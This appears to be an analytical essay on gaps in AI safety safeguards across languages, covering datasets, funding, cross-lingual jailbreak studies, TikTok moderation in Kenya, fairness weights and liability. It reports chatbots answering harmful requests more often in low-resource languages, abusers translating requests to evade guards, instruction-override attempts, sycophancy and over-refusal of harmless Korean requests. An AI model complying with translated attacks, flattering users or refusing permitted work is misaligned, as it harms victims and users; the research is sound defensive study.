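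Finding annotators may be harder than funding them. The usual online platforms had none for African languages, so the AfriHate team recruited and trained 78 people itself. In a small team, each person reads a lot of abuse. Only three people labelled the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, and each tweet got three labels, so each person probably read all 6,415 tweets classed as hateful or abusive. They could stop at any time. Ning and colleagues gave their annotators access to mental health care and regular check-ins, and developers should budget for both. Withdrawing the project would spare the annotators, but speakers would still encounter the abuse online, without the filter.

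Native data also take years to collect. Lacuna Fund's *Announcing Awards for African Language Datasets* lists AfriHate among the fund's 2021 grants. In 2022 IRCAI, a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, said the project covered 14 languages, and the finished work, covering 15, appeared in January 2025. By then its newest tweets were from 2023, and Twitter had ended the free researcher access that made the collection possible. Slang changes faster than such datasets can be built, so a safeguard needs new examples regularly, and a single grant won't pay for them.

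### Who pays

Foundations and public research funds provide most of the money for these projects. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre founded the Lacuna Fund, which supported AfriHate. Qatar's national research fund supported the Albanian test. The Ford Foundation has granted the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute $1 million to support a federation of African language technology startups from August 2025 to July 2028. That is about $333,000 a year for a broad range of services, of which safety data could be only a part.

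Schlaepfer argues that the market has not paid for better AI in these languages and probably won't, because competition directs money to a few frontier models built for dominant languages. The economics of safeguards support his argument. A safeguard costs about as much for a language with 100,000 speakers as for one with 100 million, but revenue depends on how many people use the product and what they can pay. Even having many speakers doesn't guarantee investment. *IndicGuard* (2026) notes that nearly a billion people speak Indic languages, yet safety research has largely neglected them. If one company pays for a dataset and publishes it, its competitors can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to go first.

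Governments could pay for native tests and make them available to every developer, keeping some test cases secret so that nobody can train on them. They could raise the money through a levy on developers, such as a small share of revenue. A levy would stop companies from gaining an advantage by refusing to contribute. Because it would not depend on which languages a developer supports, a company could not avoid paying by dropping Igbo. However, a developer might treat the payment as permission to release a weak safeguard, much as a company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

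### Releasing now and investing later

A developer could release the system with the gap and commit to closing it by a certain date. This answers the complaint that deployment lets a company neglect a language forever, but it doesn't help the people the safeguard fails before that date. In the invented example, the guard misses 390 of every 1,000 harmful messages in the badly translated language. If a native safeguard would miss 150, and 1,000 harmful messages arrive each month, each month of waiting means 240 additional misses. That adds up to 8,640 over three years, which is roughly how long AfriHate took.

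A commitment therefore can't justify releasing a feature that would otherwise be too dangerous. It is more persuasive for a feature whose benefits already outweigh the harm, such as homework help, where the remaining complaint is that some speakers are less protected than others. Even then, a developer that knew about the gap should explain why it didn't start the native work earlier.

The commitment also needs a measurable target, which should be a maximum miss rate and a maximum over-blocking rate on a test that speakers of the language write and an outside body runs. A developer could easily meet a spending target without helping anyone, by buying machine-translated prompts and calling them multilingual safety data. A promise to collect native examples is better, but the Yorùbá result shows that these may not be enough.

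Someone other than the developer must also be able to impose consequences. Schlaepfer proposes several forms of leverage. Governments could make public contracts conditional on investment in languages and withhold payment if a developer missed its target. Archives and public broadcasters could license their recordings and texts only in return for better performance and safety, with the licence ending if the developer breaks its promise. Regulators could add language-specific checks to the tests they require before release.

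These levers are weakest for the people who need them most, because their governments may buy little software and their communities may have few digital texts to license. Ending a licence also does not undo the training a developer has already done. Schlaepfer therefore wants representatives of different languages to form alliances and bargain together. Another option is to have the developer deposit the cost of the native safeguard with an independent body before release. If the developer missed the date, the body could pay a university or a speakers' organization to do the work, and the developer would have to switch off the riskier features until the new safeguard passed the test.

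## How large the gap is now, and whether it is closing

If the gap is small and shrinking, restricting a language deprives its speakers of a useful product for little extra safety, and a native safeguard that takes three years to build may be finished after the problem has gone. Conditions such as published error rates, restricted features or a funded deadline are easier to defend if the gap is large and lasting. In 2023, several experiments, including one by Yong, Menghini and Bach, found that chatbots were much more likely to answer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. Tests published in 2026 give conflicting results on how much of that difference remains.

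Most of these tests measure a chatbot's trained refusals, which are a poor guide to where a pivot-based guard will fail.

### Evidence that the gap has narrowed

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail, a 2023 test with the same harmful prompts in ten languages. They collected 81,900 responses from 13 models. On average, 22.2% of responses were unsafe in the high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 24.5% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The table shows the difference for each model. A positive number means more unsafe responses in the low-resource languages.

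| Model | Developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
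| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | +17.4 |

The median gap is −0.1 points, and without the last three models the average is also close to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap has largely closed for the most capable models. They add that the gap is within one point of zero for all such models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

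They also report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with the size of the sample. If the responses were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than one point. Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so this calculation understates how much the difference could vary by chance, but the remaining difference may well be real.

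In these results, newer or larger models don't always have smaller gaps. Llama 3.1 has the largest gap, while Gemma 2, which is about as small, has a gap of under one point. Both are from 2024, although Lee and colleagues date all 13 models to 2025 and 2026. Mistral Large 3 is recent and has 675 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but its gap is nearly nine points. A developer therefore has to test its own model rather than rely on its age or size.

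Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 configurations did worst in English on the same MultiJail prompts. Twenty of the 22 were Grok or DeepSeek configurations, and all 61 were settings of only 16 models. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. When the researchers repeated the analysis with another set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but the group no longer included eight of the Grok configurations and now included eight of OpenAI's. Whether a chatbot does worst in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

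Even where the gap is reversed, speakers of other languages may be less protected than they would be with another chatbot. Grok was safest in Bengali, but it still answered 12.3% of harmful prompts in that language. No configuration from the other four developers averaged more than 11.8% across all ten languages.

A study by government institutes, which used more human checking, found a somewhat larger gap. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They used up to 699 prompts per language in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. People who knew each language reviewed the responses and overruled the automated judge when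 they disagreed with it.

A response counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. The two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable responses, but the report doesn't specify which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Well-resourced languages such as Mandarin and Japanese also scored lower.

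The results varied by type of harm. Protection was weakest against attempts to override the model's instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. Both models did best on requests to violate intellectual property. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm, so the choice of model could matter more to a Swahili speaker than the average gap between languages.

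The exercise's reported results come from only one run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. Both models tested have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, so the results don't describe the closed models that had the smallest gaps in the repeat of MultiJail.

### Evidence that it persists

The worst results come from small open models and from languages missing from the other tests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to suit local speech and culture.

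The researchers looked for a refusal signal inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer to the next. Earlier research found that harmful prompts shift these numbers in a consistent direction linked to refusal. To find this direction in English, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This difference is *e*, and *a* is the corresponding difference in an African language. The share of the English signal that reappears in the African language is (*e* · *a*)/(*e* · *e*), where the dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. A share of 100% means the full English signal is present, and a negative share means the shift is in the opposite direction.

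For the directly translated prompts, this share was between −7% and 9% in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. Rewriting the prompts to fit the local culture had no consistent effect, so unfamiliar cultural references don't explain most of the loss.

A chatbot with a weak signal might still refuse a harmful request through some other mechanism. Oppong and colleagues therefore also calculated how likely the models were to produce one of several standard refusals, which averaged only about 1%. But their table has no English row for comparison, and the figure leaves out refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language.

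Native speakers who read the responses found one in fluent Swahili that helped with a harmful request. They also found many that repeated the prompt, switched languages or made no sense. Such responses fail the user, but they rarely give an abuser anything useful. The models also split Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the measurements. The researchers say larger models may behave differently.

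Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured a different weakness, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one response that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which one the model was more likely to produce. They averaged the likelihood scores over the word fragments in each response so that longer responses were not at a disadvantage.

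All six models preferred the agreeing response more often in five languages almost absent from their instruction training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous subjects. Qwen 2.5's, for example, was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities and drug use.

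Two models had almost no gap between well-resourced languages and a middle group of 14 languages with moderate or limited data, such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Gemma 3 agreed 0.8 points more often in the middle group, and Sarvam-M agreed 1.0 points less often. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training that covered those languages. If they are right, developers can close the gap for the languages they train on, but speakers of other languages can't count on benefiting.

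The measure is weak in the languages with the largest gaps. A model that understands almost no Lao will still rate one of two Lao sentences as more likely, perhaps because that sentence uses more common wording. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore occur because the model doesn't understand the sentences. Also, a chatbot that endorses a foolish opinion may still refuse to explain how to make a poison.

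### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the models they tested. The smallest gaps in refusals are mostly in large commercial models, and the most worrying results are from small open ones. The repeat of MultiJail is therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer that builds on a leading commercial model, but not for a local company or charity that runs a 7-billion-parameter model on its own computers. Companies have also released newer models since these tests, so even where the results were favourable, the gap may now be smaller or larger.

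Lee and colleagues counted Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource, but each has tens of millions of speakers and far more text than Twi or Lao. Results for these three can't show whether the gap has closed for smaller languages. The tests of refusals cover at most ten languages each, and the sycophancy study covers 38 but doesn't measure refusals.

The two most favourable results also come from the same test, MultiJail. It has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its prompts or similar ones. That would make newer models' safeguards look more equal across languages on this test than they are on messages the models haven't seen.

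The phrasing of a request can even reverse the gap. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean on 1,235 national security and public safety tasks. When the prompts disguised the harmful request, for example as fiction, 14 models produced less harmful content in Korean, by about 10 points on a severity-weighted scale. When the researchers asked for the same thing plainly, the average difference in compliance rates fell to about one point. Closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, but the five open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. The researchers had refined the disguises against English-centred models, and the disguises probably lost some of their effect in translation.

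Lower harm in Korean also came partly from models refusing more requests of every kind. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. On a test with only harmful prompts, this would look like better protection, even though Korean speakers also lose useful answers.

Judging the responses is another source of error. In the joint exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common reason was that the judge accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful information. Tests without human reviewers would miss such failures.

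Zhang and colleagues also used an automated judge, but they compared it with two human evaluators on 300 responses. The evaluators agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of them. Native speakers helped with this check only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages, the check relied on Google Translate, so in Swahili and Javanese it had the same weakness as a pivot-based safeguard.

### Equal refusals and an unequal guard

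Even if a chatbot refuses equally well in every language, a pivot-based guard in front of it can protect people unequally. In the earlier invented example, the guard misses 67 of 1,000 harmful messages in the well-translated language and 390 in the badly translated one. Multiplying these numbers by the share of harmful messages that the chatbot answers gives the number of harmful answers that reach users.

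| Share of harmful messages the chatbot answers | Harmful answers, well-translated language | Harmful answers, badly translated language |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% and 24.5%, the averages in the MultiJail repeat | 15 | 96 |
| 22.2% in both languages | 15 | 87 |
| 3% in both languages | 2 | 12 |

Making the chatbot's refusals equal in both languages reduces the difference between them only slightly, from 81 harmful answers to 72, because the guard causes most of the difference. Making the chatbot much safer in both languages reduces it to 10. A rate of 3% is realistic on this kind of test, since DeepSeek averaged about that in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

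A developer therefore has a stronger case for deploying a weak guard if its chatbot rarely answers harmful requests in any language than if it answers many of them at the same rate in every language. The calculation assumes that the chatbot refuses the harmful messages the guard misses as often as it refuses others. If slang or mixed languages confuse both the guard and the chatbot, the true figures would be higher.

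### Translation quality and the worst mistakes

Translation errors can also distort the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of a particular translated prompt from other reasons for failure. They modelled the probability of a safe response as

σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The chatbot's general safety is *θ*, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is *β*, and *γ* is the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts. The remainder, *τ*, is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. The factor *α* reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. A high *τ* means that chatbots failed on the prompt more often than their general safety, the prompt and the language would predict.

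Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translated prompts, and their ratings had almost no correlation with *τ*. But they judged 40 of the prompts to be poor or unintelligible, and these had an average *τ* of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the well-translated ones. Because these 40 were only about 4% of the prompts, even a large effect on them hardly changes the correlation. The effect is easier to see among the 50 prompts with the most extreme values of *τ*, where six were severe mistranslations and about two would be expected by chance.

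In one of the six, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car isn't dangerous, so the high *τ* probably reflects a mistake in the test. Correcting such prompts could make the measured gap smaller. In a pivot-based system, the same mistake would be a real failure, because the guard would check a request about warming a car while the chatbot received the user's original request about hot-wiring one.

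The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that translation quality is unimportant for a pivot-based guard. It comes from chatbots that read the translated prompts directly, and nearly all the prompts were intelligible. The prompts were also translated from English into other languages, while a guard translates into English. The result can't be used to predict what happens when a machine translates Igbo slang into English and gets 40% of the messages wrong.

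The outliers show that a good average isn't enough to call a language well-translated. Suppose a translator gets 96% of harmful messages right, so that by the earlier formula the guard catches about 92% of them. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 harmful messages are about drugs, and that all 40 mistranslations are among them because the translator doesn't know the drugs' local names. The guard then catches only 61% of the drug messages, the same share as in the badly translated language of the invented example. The language is well-translated for threats and fraud but not for drugs. A developer should therefore decide separately for each type of harm whether a language counts as well-translated, based on how often the harmful meaning survives translation into English.

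Good translation doesn't remove every difference. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translation ratings but extreme values of *τ*. They found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a racial slur specific to the United States. Because the sample was so small, Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a possible cause of some outliers.

### The measurement that would settle it

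No study measures the gap in a pivot-based system and tracks it over time. Zhang and colleagues say that no current test is at once broad, written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. An automated check rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless. Comparable prompts are also hard to write, because a request that breaks the law in one country may be legal in another. The Canadian reviewers in the joint exercise pointed this out about a prompt concerning T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

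In a suitable test, native speakers of each language would write harmful and harmless messages about the same list of situations, including messages with slang and mixed languages. A bilingual person would also translate each message carefully into English. The developer would then run the guard once with its own machine translations and once with the human ones. The difference between the two miss rates would be the loss caused by the machine translator. If a gap with English remained with the human translations, the classifier would more likely be the cause, for instance because it has no category for a local form of abuse.

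The developer would also send the original messages to the chatbot, with and without the guard, and have native speakers judge the responses. This would show how many harmful answers reach users and how many harmless requests the system turns away. An outside body could keep some messages secret and repeat the test every year on the current system, with enough cases to tell a real change from chance.

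Deploying now would be easier to defend if few harmful answers got through in any language and the numbers for different languages converged from year to year. If the gap persisted, comparing the two runs of the guard would show where to spend money. A large improvement with human translations would be a reason to fund a better translator, while a small one would be a reason to fund native data and categories.

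## Who bears the remaining risk

Miss rates and over-blocking rates measure how often a safeguard errs, but judging whether a gap between languages is fair also requires knowing whom the errors harm. A missed message may endanger the person who wrote it, a neighbour, or a stranger in another country. These people differ in how much they gain from the product and whether they chose to use it.

| Person affected | Error | Uses the product? | How they learn of the error |
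|---|---|---|---|
| User who gets a dangerous answer | Miss | Yes | Often only after acting on it |
| Target of abuse or of a planned crime | Miss | Perhaps not | After the harm, rarely with its cause |
| Speaker whose harmless message the guard stops | Over-blocking | Yes | At once, rarely with the reason |
| Victim of an abuser who picks a weak language | Miss | Perhaps not | After the harm, rarely with its cause |
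| Local organization that offers the chatbot | Both | Buys it | Through complaints |
| Developer | Both | Sells it | Through tests and complaints |

The target of a user's abuse may gain nothing from the AI, whereas a patient who gets a dangerous answer has at least had the chance to gain from its good ones.

Weak safeguards in one language also endanger people who don't speak it, because abusers who write English can translate their requests into it. In the invented example used so far, translating raises an abuser's chance of getting past the safeguard from 7% to 39% per attempt. The victim may speak only English, so English speakers have an interest in good safeguards for Igbo and Lao too. That interest is limited because abusers can also keep rephrasing a request in English. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 52% in English and 99%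 in the language with weak safeguards. Real attempts resemble one another, so both chances are probably lower.

A clinic that offers the chatbot hears the complaints and may have to pay a nurse to check its answers, but it can't fix the translator. The developer can fix it but may have little financial reason to do so.

### TikTok in Kenya

TikTok's moderation in Kenya shows who bears such errors. The company moderates videos rather than guarding a chatbot, and reporters have not established whether its tools first translate speech into English. But automated systems made 91% of its removals worldwide from July to September 2025, according to TechCabal's *TikTok removes over 580,000 videos in Kenya for content violation* (2026).

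Bereket Tsegay worked as a moderator at TikTok's hub in Kenya. He spoke Amharic, but his queue also contained videos in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. If the pictures looked harmless and nobody had reported the video, he usually left it up. If many people had reported it, he took it down. The Christian Science Monitor published his account in March 2026, and Chamisa (2026) retells it in an article for Global Voices.

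A moderator who works this way leaves hateful speech online if the pictures are harmless, and can remove a lawful video because a group of people reported it together. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026) records Inform Africa's allegation in March 2026 that this was happening to Ethiopian creators. TikTok (2026) replied that it acts on violations of its rules, however many reports it receives, and that the article's only evidence was a few anecdotal opinions. TikTok's description of its policy and Tsegay's account of his work could both be accurate, since a moderator who doesn't understand a video can't apply the rules to its words.

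One man's account doesn't show how common the practice was. A former moderator had made a similar complaint in the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 report *Disinformation on TikTok Gaslights Political Tensions Ahead of Kenya's 2022 Elections*. But *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that TikTok's Swahili moderators reviewed only English and Swahili content from East Africa. That study, for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, draws on 23 interviews and a survey of 143 social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. The conflicting accounts may describe different teams or periods.

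Elswah found a related problem among moderators who knew the language. The outsourcing companies in Nairobi hired almost exclusively Kenyans to judge Swahili posts from all of East Africa. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. A former moderator described guessing what Tanzanian posts meant, asking a quality analyst who was also Kenyan, and losing marks when the guess was wrong.

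TikTok publishes the number of videos it removes in Kenya, but readers can learn little about errors from that number. The table combines figures from Chamisa, TechCabal, The Standard's *TikTok removes more than 884,000 videos in Kenya over guideline violations* and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The figures for the end of 2025 come from an earlier allAfrica article.

| Period | Videos removed in Kenya | Share removed before any user report |
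|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Over 450,000 | – |
| April–June 2025 | 592,000 | – |
| July–September 2025 | Over 580,000 | 99.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 820,552 | 99.9% |
| January–March 2026 | Over 884,000 | – |
| April–June 2026 | 750,185 | 99.8% |

The last column shows the share of removed videos that TikTok took down before anyone reported them. It isn't a catch rate, because it leaves out harmful videos that stayed online. Suppose 1,000 hateful videos appear in Dholuo. The system catches 50, and a user's report leads to the removal of one more. TikTok could then say that it took down 98% of the removed videos before anyone reported them, although 949 hateful videos are still online.

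Wrongful removals are hard to count too. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, found his TikTok account gone one morning in February 2025. He appealed and got it back but never learned why it had disappeared, so nobody outside the company can tell whether language played a part. In its defence, TikTok says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide from October to December 2025. If the rate in Kenya was 5%, about 41,000 Kenyan videos came back in that quarter. The true number could be much higher or lower, because Kenya hardly affects the global average. In the previous quarter, when TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide, reversing every Kenyan removal would have raised the global restoration rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

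People also interpret the same error differently. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, which compares four languages, finds that Tamil and Quechua speakers were more likely than Swahili speakers to see restrictions as an attempt to silence them. A developer that treats a blocked message as only a minor inconvenience would overlook this loss of trust.

Lists of banned words can lead platforms to remove acceptable posts and miss harmful ones. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board on political speech in Kenya, TLJT (2025) urged Meta to consider the context before removing a post that contains a listed slur. A BBC investigation of TikTok, which Gazeta carries in Portuguese as *'Me vendo no TikTok'*, found coded slang in livestreams that advertised sexual services. A former moderator in Kenya said that the company's guide to banned sexual terms did not cover slang. Three women told the BBC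 they had begun selling such content on TikTok as teenagers. TikTok said it has zero tolerance for sexual exploitation.

Chamisa reports that hate speech in Swahili also goes undetected, but gives no rate. People who report abuse often get no help. Only about 46% of the people in Elswah's survey who had reported content on any platform said the platform had acted. One Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated a relative. A month later she emailed someone she knew at Meta, a contact most victims don't have, and the account was gone within two hours.

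TikTok told the Monitor that it combines technology and human moderation in many languages, but it declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover. In 2023, its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* grouped every language that was the main language of less than 2% of human moderators under "Other languages". TikTok says it employs 40,000 moderators, according to the BBC, so a language in that group could have none or nearly 800. Kenyan speakers of these languages therefore can't tell whether anyone can judge what they post or what others post about them. The Standard reports that two Kenyan public bodies belong to a joint working group with TikTok on hate speech and other harmful content. Those bodies could ask TikTok for the list of languages there.

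Hiring more speakers would reduce these errors, but it would also expose more people to disturbing material. Moderators told Elswah that they reviewed hundreds of items a day, and one had a daily target of a thousand, which leaves less than half a minute for each. In September 2026 a French union and two Kenyan organizations gave formal notice to Teleperformance, an outsourcing company that has supplied TikTok with moderators, over its Kenyan operations. They allege that moderators can face violent content for more than eight hours a day and that the company presents some foreign employees to the authorities as trainees, according to Africanews' *Teleperformance Kenya faces allegations over workers’ rights* (2026). The company hires foreigners partly because it needs speakers of many languages in one place, according to allAfrica. No court has ruled on the allegations. If three months of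 mediation fail, the organizations could sue in France under a law that requires large companies to prevent rights abuses in their subsidiaries.

### How the choice of average decides who counts

TikTok's global restoration rate gives every removed video the same weight, so countries with few removals hardly count. A developer that averages miss rates across languages has to choose weights too. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose a formula that makes the choice explicit. The weight of language *l* is

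*d*ₗ = *n*ₗ^τ / Σₖ *n*ₖ^τ,

where *n*ₗ is its number of speakers and the sum runs over all languages *k*. If the exponent τ is 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers. If τ is 0, all languages count equally, and values in between give small languages more weight than their speakers alone would. Blasi and colleagues multiply each weight by how well a technology works in that language and add up the results. The same weights can be applied to miss rates, although the three researchers didn't design them for this.

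Suppose a safeguard covers three languages with 900, 90 and 10 million speakers and misses 7%, 20% and 40% of harmful messages, respectively. The developer has the resources for only one improvement, which can cut the miss rate either to 5% in the largest language or to 10% in the smallest.

| Measure | Today | Largest language cut to 5% | Smallest language cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by speakers (τ = 1) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
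| In between (τ = 0.5) | 12.3% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| All languages equal (τ = 0) | 22.3% | 21.7% | 12.3% |
| Worst language only | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The speaker-weighted rate favours the largest language, and the other three measures favour the smallest. The two investments are equally good when 2 × 900^τ = 30 × 10^τ, or when τ is about 0.60. Two developers with the same test results and the same budget could make opposite decisions if one used an exponent of 0.5 and the other used 0.7.

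Blasi and colleagues found similar shifts when they asked which real languages to prioritise. Weighting by number of speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. As the weighting moved towards treating all languages equally, it favoured first languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, then those of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. They also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. A company that invests where revenue is highest also uses a weighted average, but it weights languages by money instead of speakers.

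The exponent reflects how many people speak a language but not how well the safeguard serves them. At τ = 0, Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, counts as much as Hausa, with tens of millions, even if the safeguard already works well in Icelandic. So a developer who cares about badly served people has to look at the miss rates directly. A single figure per language can also hide differences among its speakers. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering technology was about 10% less useful to Coastal Swahili speakers in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya.

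Speaker numbers are also a poor measure of who gets hurt. Few speakers of a language may use the product, and many of those who do may write to it in English. The victims of a missed message may not speak the language. A determined abuser who can use any language can choose the one with the highest miss rate, 40% in this example, and improving the safeguard in the largest language doesn't lower that rate.

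### When a developer may impose the risk

Choosing an average is partly an ethical decision. On one view, the developer should maximize total benefit minus total harm. If each speaker in the example sends one harmful message, improving the safeguard in the largest language prevents 18 million misses, while improving it in the smallest prevents 3 million. Supporters of this view see no reason to accept 15 million more misses to improve the safeguard in a smaller language, since an injury is just as bad in either language.

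On this view, however, the smallest language's safeguards may never be improved. Eliminating every miss in that language would prevent 4 million misses, while cutting the largest language's rate from 7% to 6.5% would prevent 4.5 million. Supporters can reply that each further improvement in the largest language is more expensive, so at some point the money does more good elsewhere. But that point may be far off, because a cut of half a percentage point among 900 million people prevents so many misses.

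Counting abusers who switch languages gives small languages more weight on the total-benefit view. Improving the safeguard in the smallest language lowers the highest miss rate available to these abusers from 40% to 20%. If they sent 75 million messages, this would prevent another 15 million misses, making the two investments equally beneficial. Far fewer messages would be enough if they were more dangerous than average.

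Others give priority to the worst-off. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, draw on the philosopher John Rawls to apply this idea to the choice between language models. On their approach, a developer prefers the model that does best in its weakest language, even if another has a higher average. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) cites their paper for the point that fairness also concerns how well a model works in languages with fewer resources. Unlike a demand for equal miss rates, giving priority to the weakest language provides no reason to make a safeguard worse in stronger languages.

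Strict priority for the worst-served language is hard to accept. Cutting the smallest language's miss rate from 40% to 39% would prevent 100,000 misses, yet it would take precedence over preventing 18 million in the largest. A milder version gives the worst-served extra weight but not absolute priority. In the original choice, a developer would improve the safeguard in the smallest language if it valued preventing one miss there more than preventing six in the largest. Many people might accept a ratio of two or three but hesitate at six. Speakers of the same language also differ in how well off they are. Some speakers of the worst-served language are wealthy and fluent in English, and some of the poorest and least protected people speak the largest one.

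In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. He argues that exposing someone to risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, so a large total benefit to other people is not enough. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive.

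Hansson's condition most strongly supports releasing a chatbot to users who get real help from it, such as a farmer with no other adviser. But the arrangement must also be fair, and the farmer could object that English speakers get the same help at a much lower risk. A developer could meet part of this objection by spending some of its revenue from English speakers on a safeguard in the farmer's language. The condition is hardest to meet for people who never use the product, such as the target of a hateful video in Dholuo. They would need to benefit in some other way, such as through fast removal of abuse and compensation when the safeguard fails.

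Whether a product meets Hansson's condition depends on what counts as the system. Almost any product fails if the system is the chatbot alone, because some outsider faces a tiny risk and gains nothing, but passes if the system is modern technology as a whole, because nearly everyone gains something from it. Defenders can choose a scale in between, such as all the digital services available in a community, but they must justify that choice. They also have to decide whether the developer or the speakers judge what counts as an advantage.

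### Who pays in law

Developers often use contracts to pass the cost of harm to the organizations that deploy their models. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 provides the model "as is" and requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta over their use of it. A charity that runs the model for Twi speakers could therefore owe Meta money for a weakness it can neither measure nor repair. An injured person who never agreed to the license isn't bound by it and can still try to sue Meta. Meta can then ask the charity to pay, but may bear the cost itself if the charity has no money.

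Speakers may also bring claims under discrimination law, which treats language differently across countries. Article 27 of Kenya's constitution bars the state and private persons from discriminating, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include language. A Dholuo speaker could argue that a platform discriminates indirectly if it moderates Dholuo much less reliably than English, but would still have to persuade a court that this inequality counts as discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers racial and ethnic origin but doesn't list language, so a claimant would have to show that the weak safeguard disadvantages an ethnic group.

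In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) that a school district receiving federal money had discriminated by national origin when it gave Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker challenged Alabama's English-only driving test. The Court ruled that private individuals can't sue under the federal rules against unintended discriminatory effects. This removes the most natural basis for a private lawsuit over an AI safeguard that is weak in some languages.

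Victims of abuse on social media are already turning to the courts in Kenya. Meta faces a $1.6 billion lawsuit there over the killing of the Ethiopian professor Meareg Amare, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Content moderation*. Meta can be sued in Kenya over the algorithmic amplification of harm, according to an openDemocracy report discussed in *Outsourced But Not Out Of Mind*, from the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech. This does not settle whether the company is liable.

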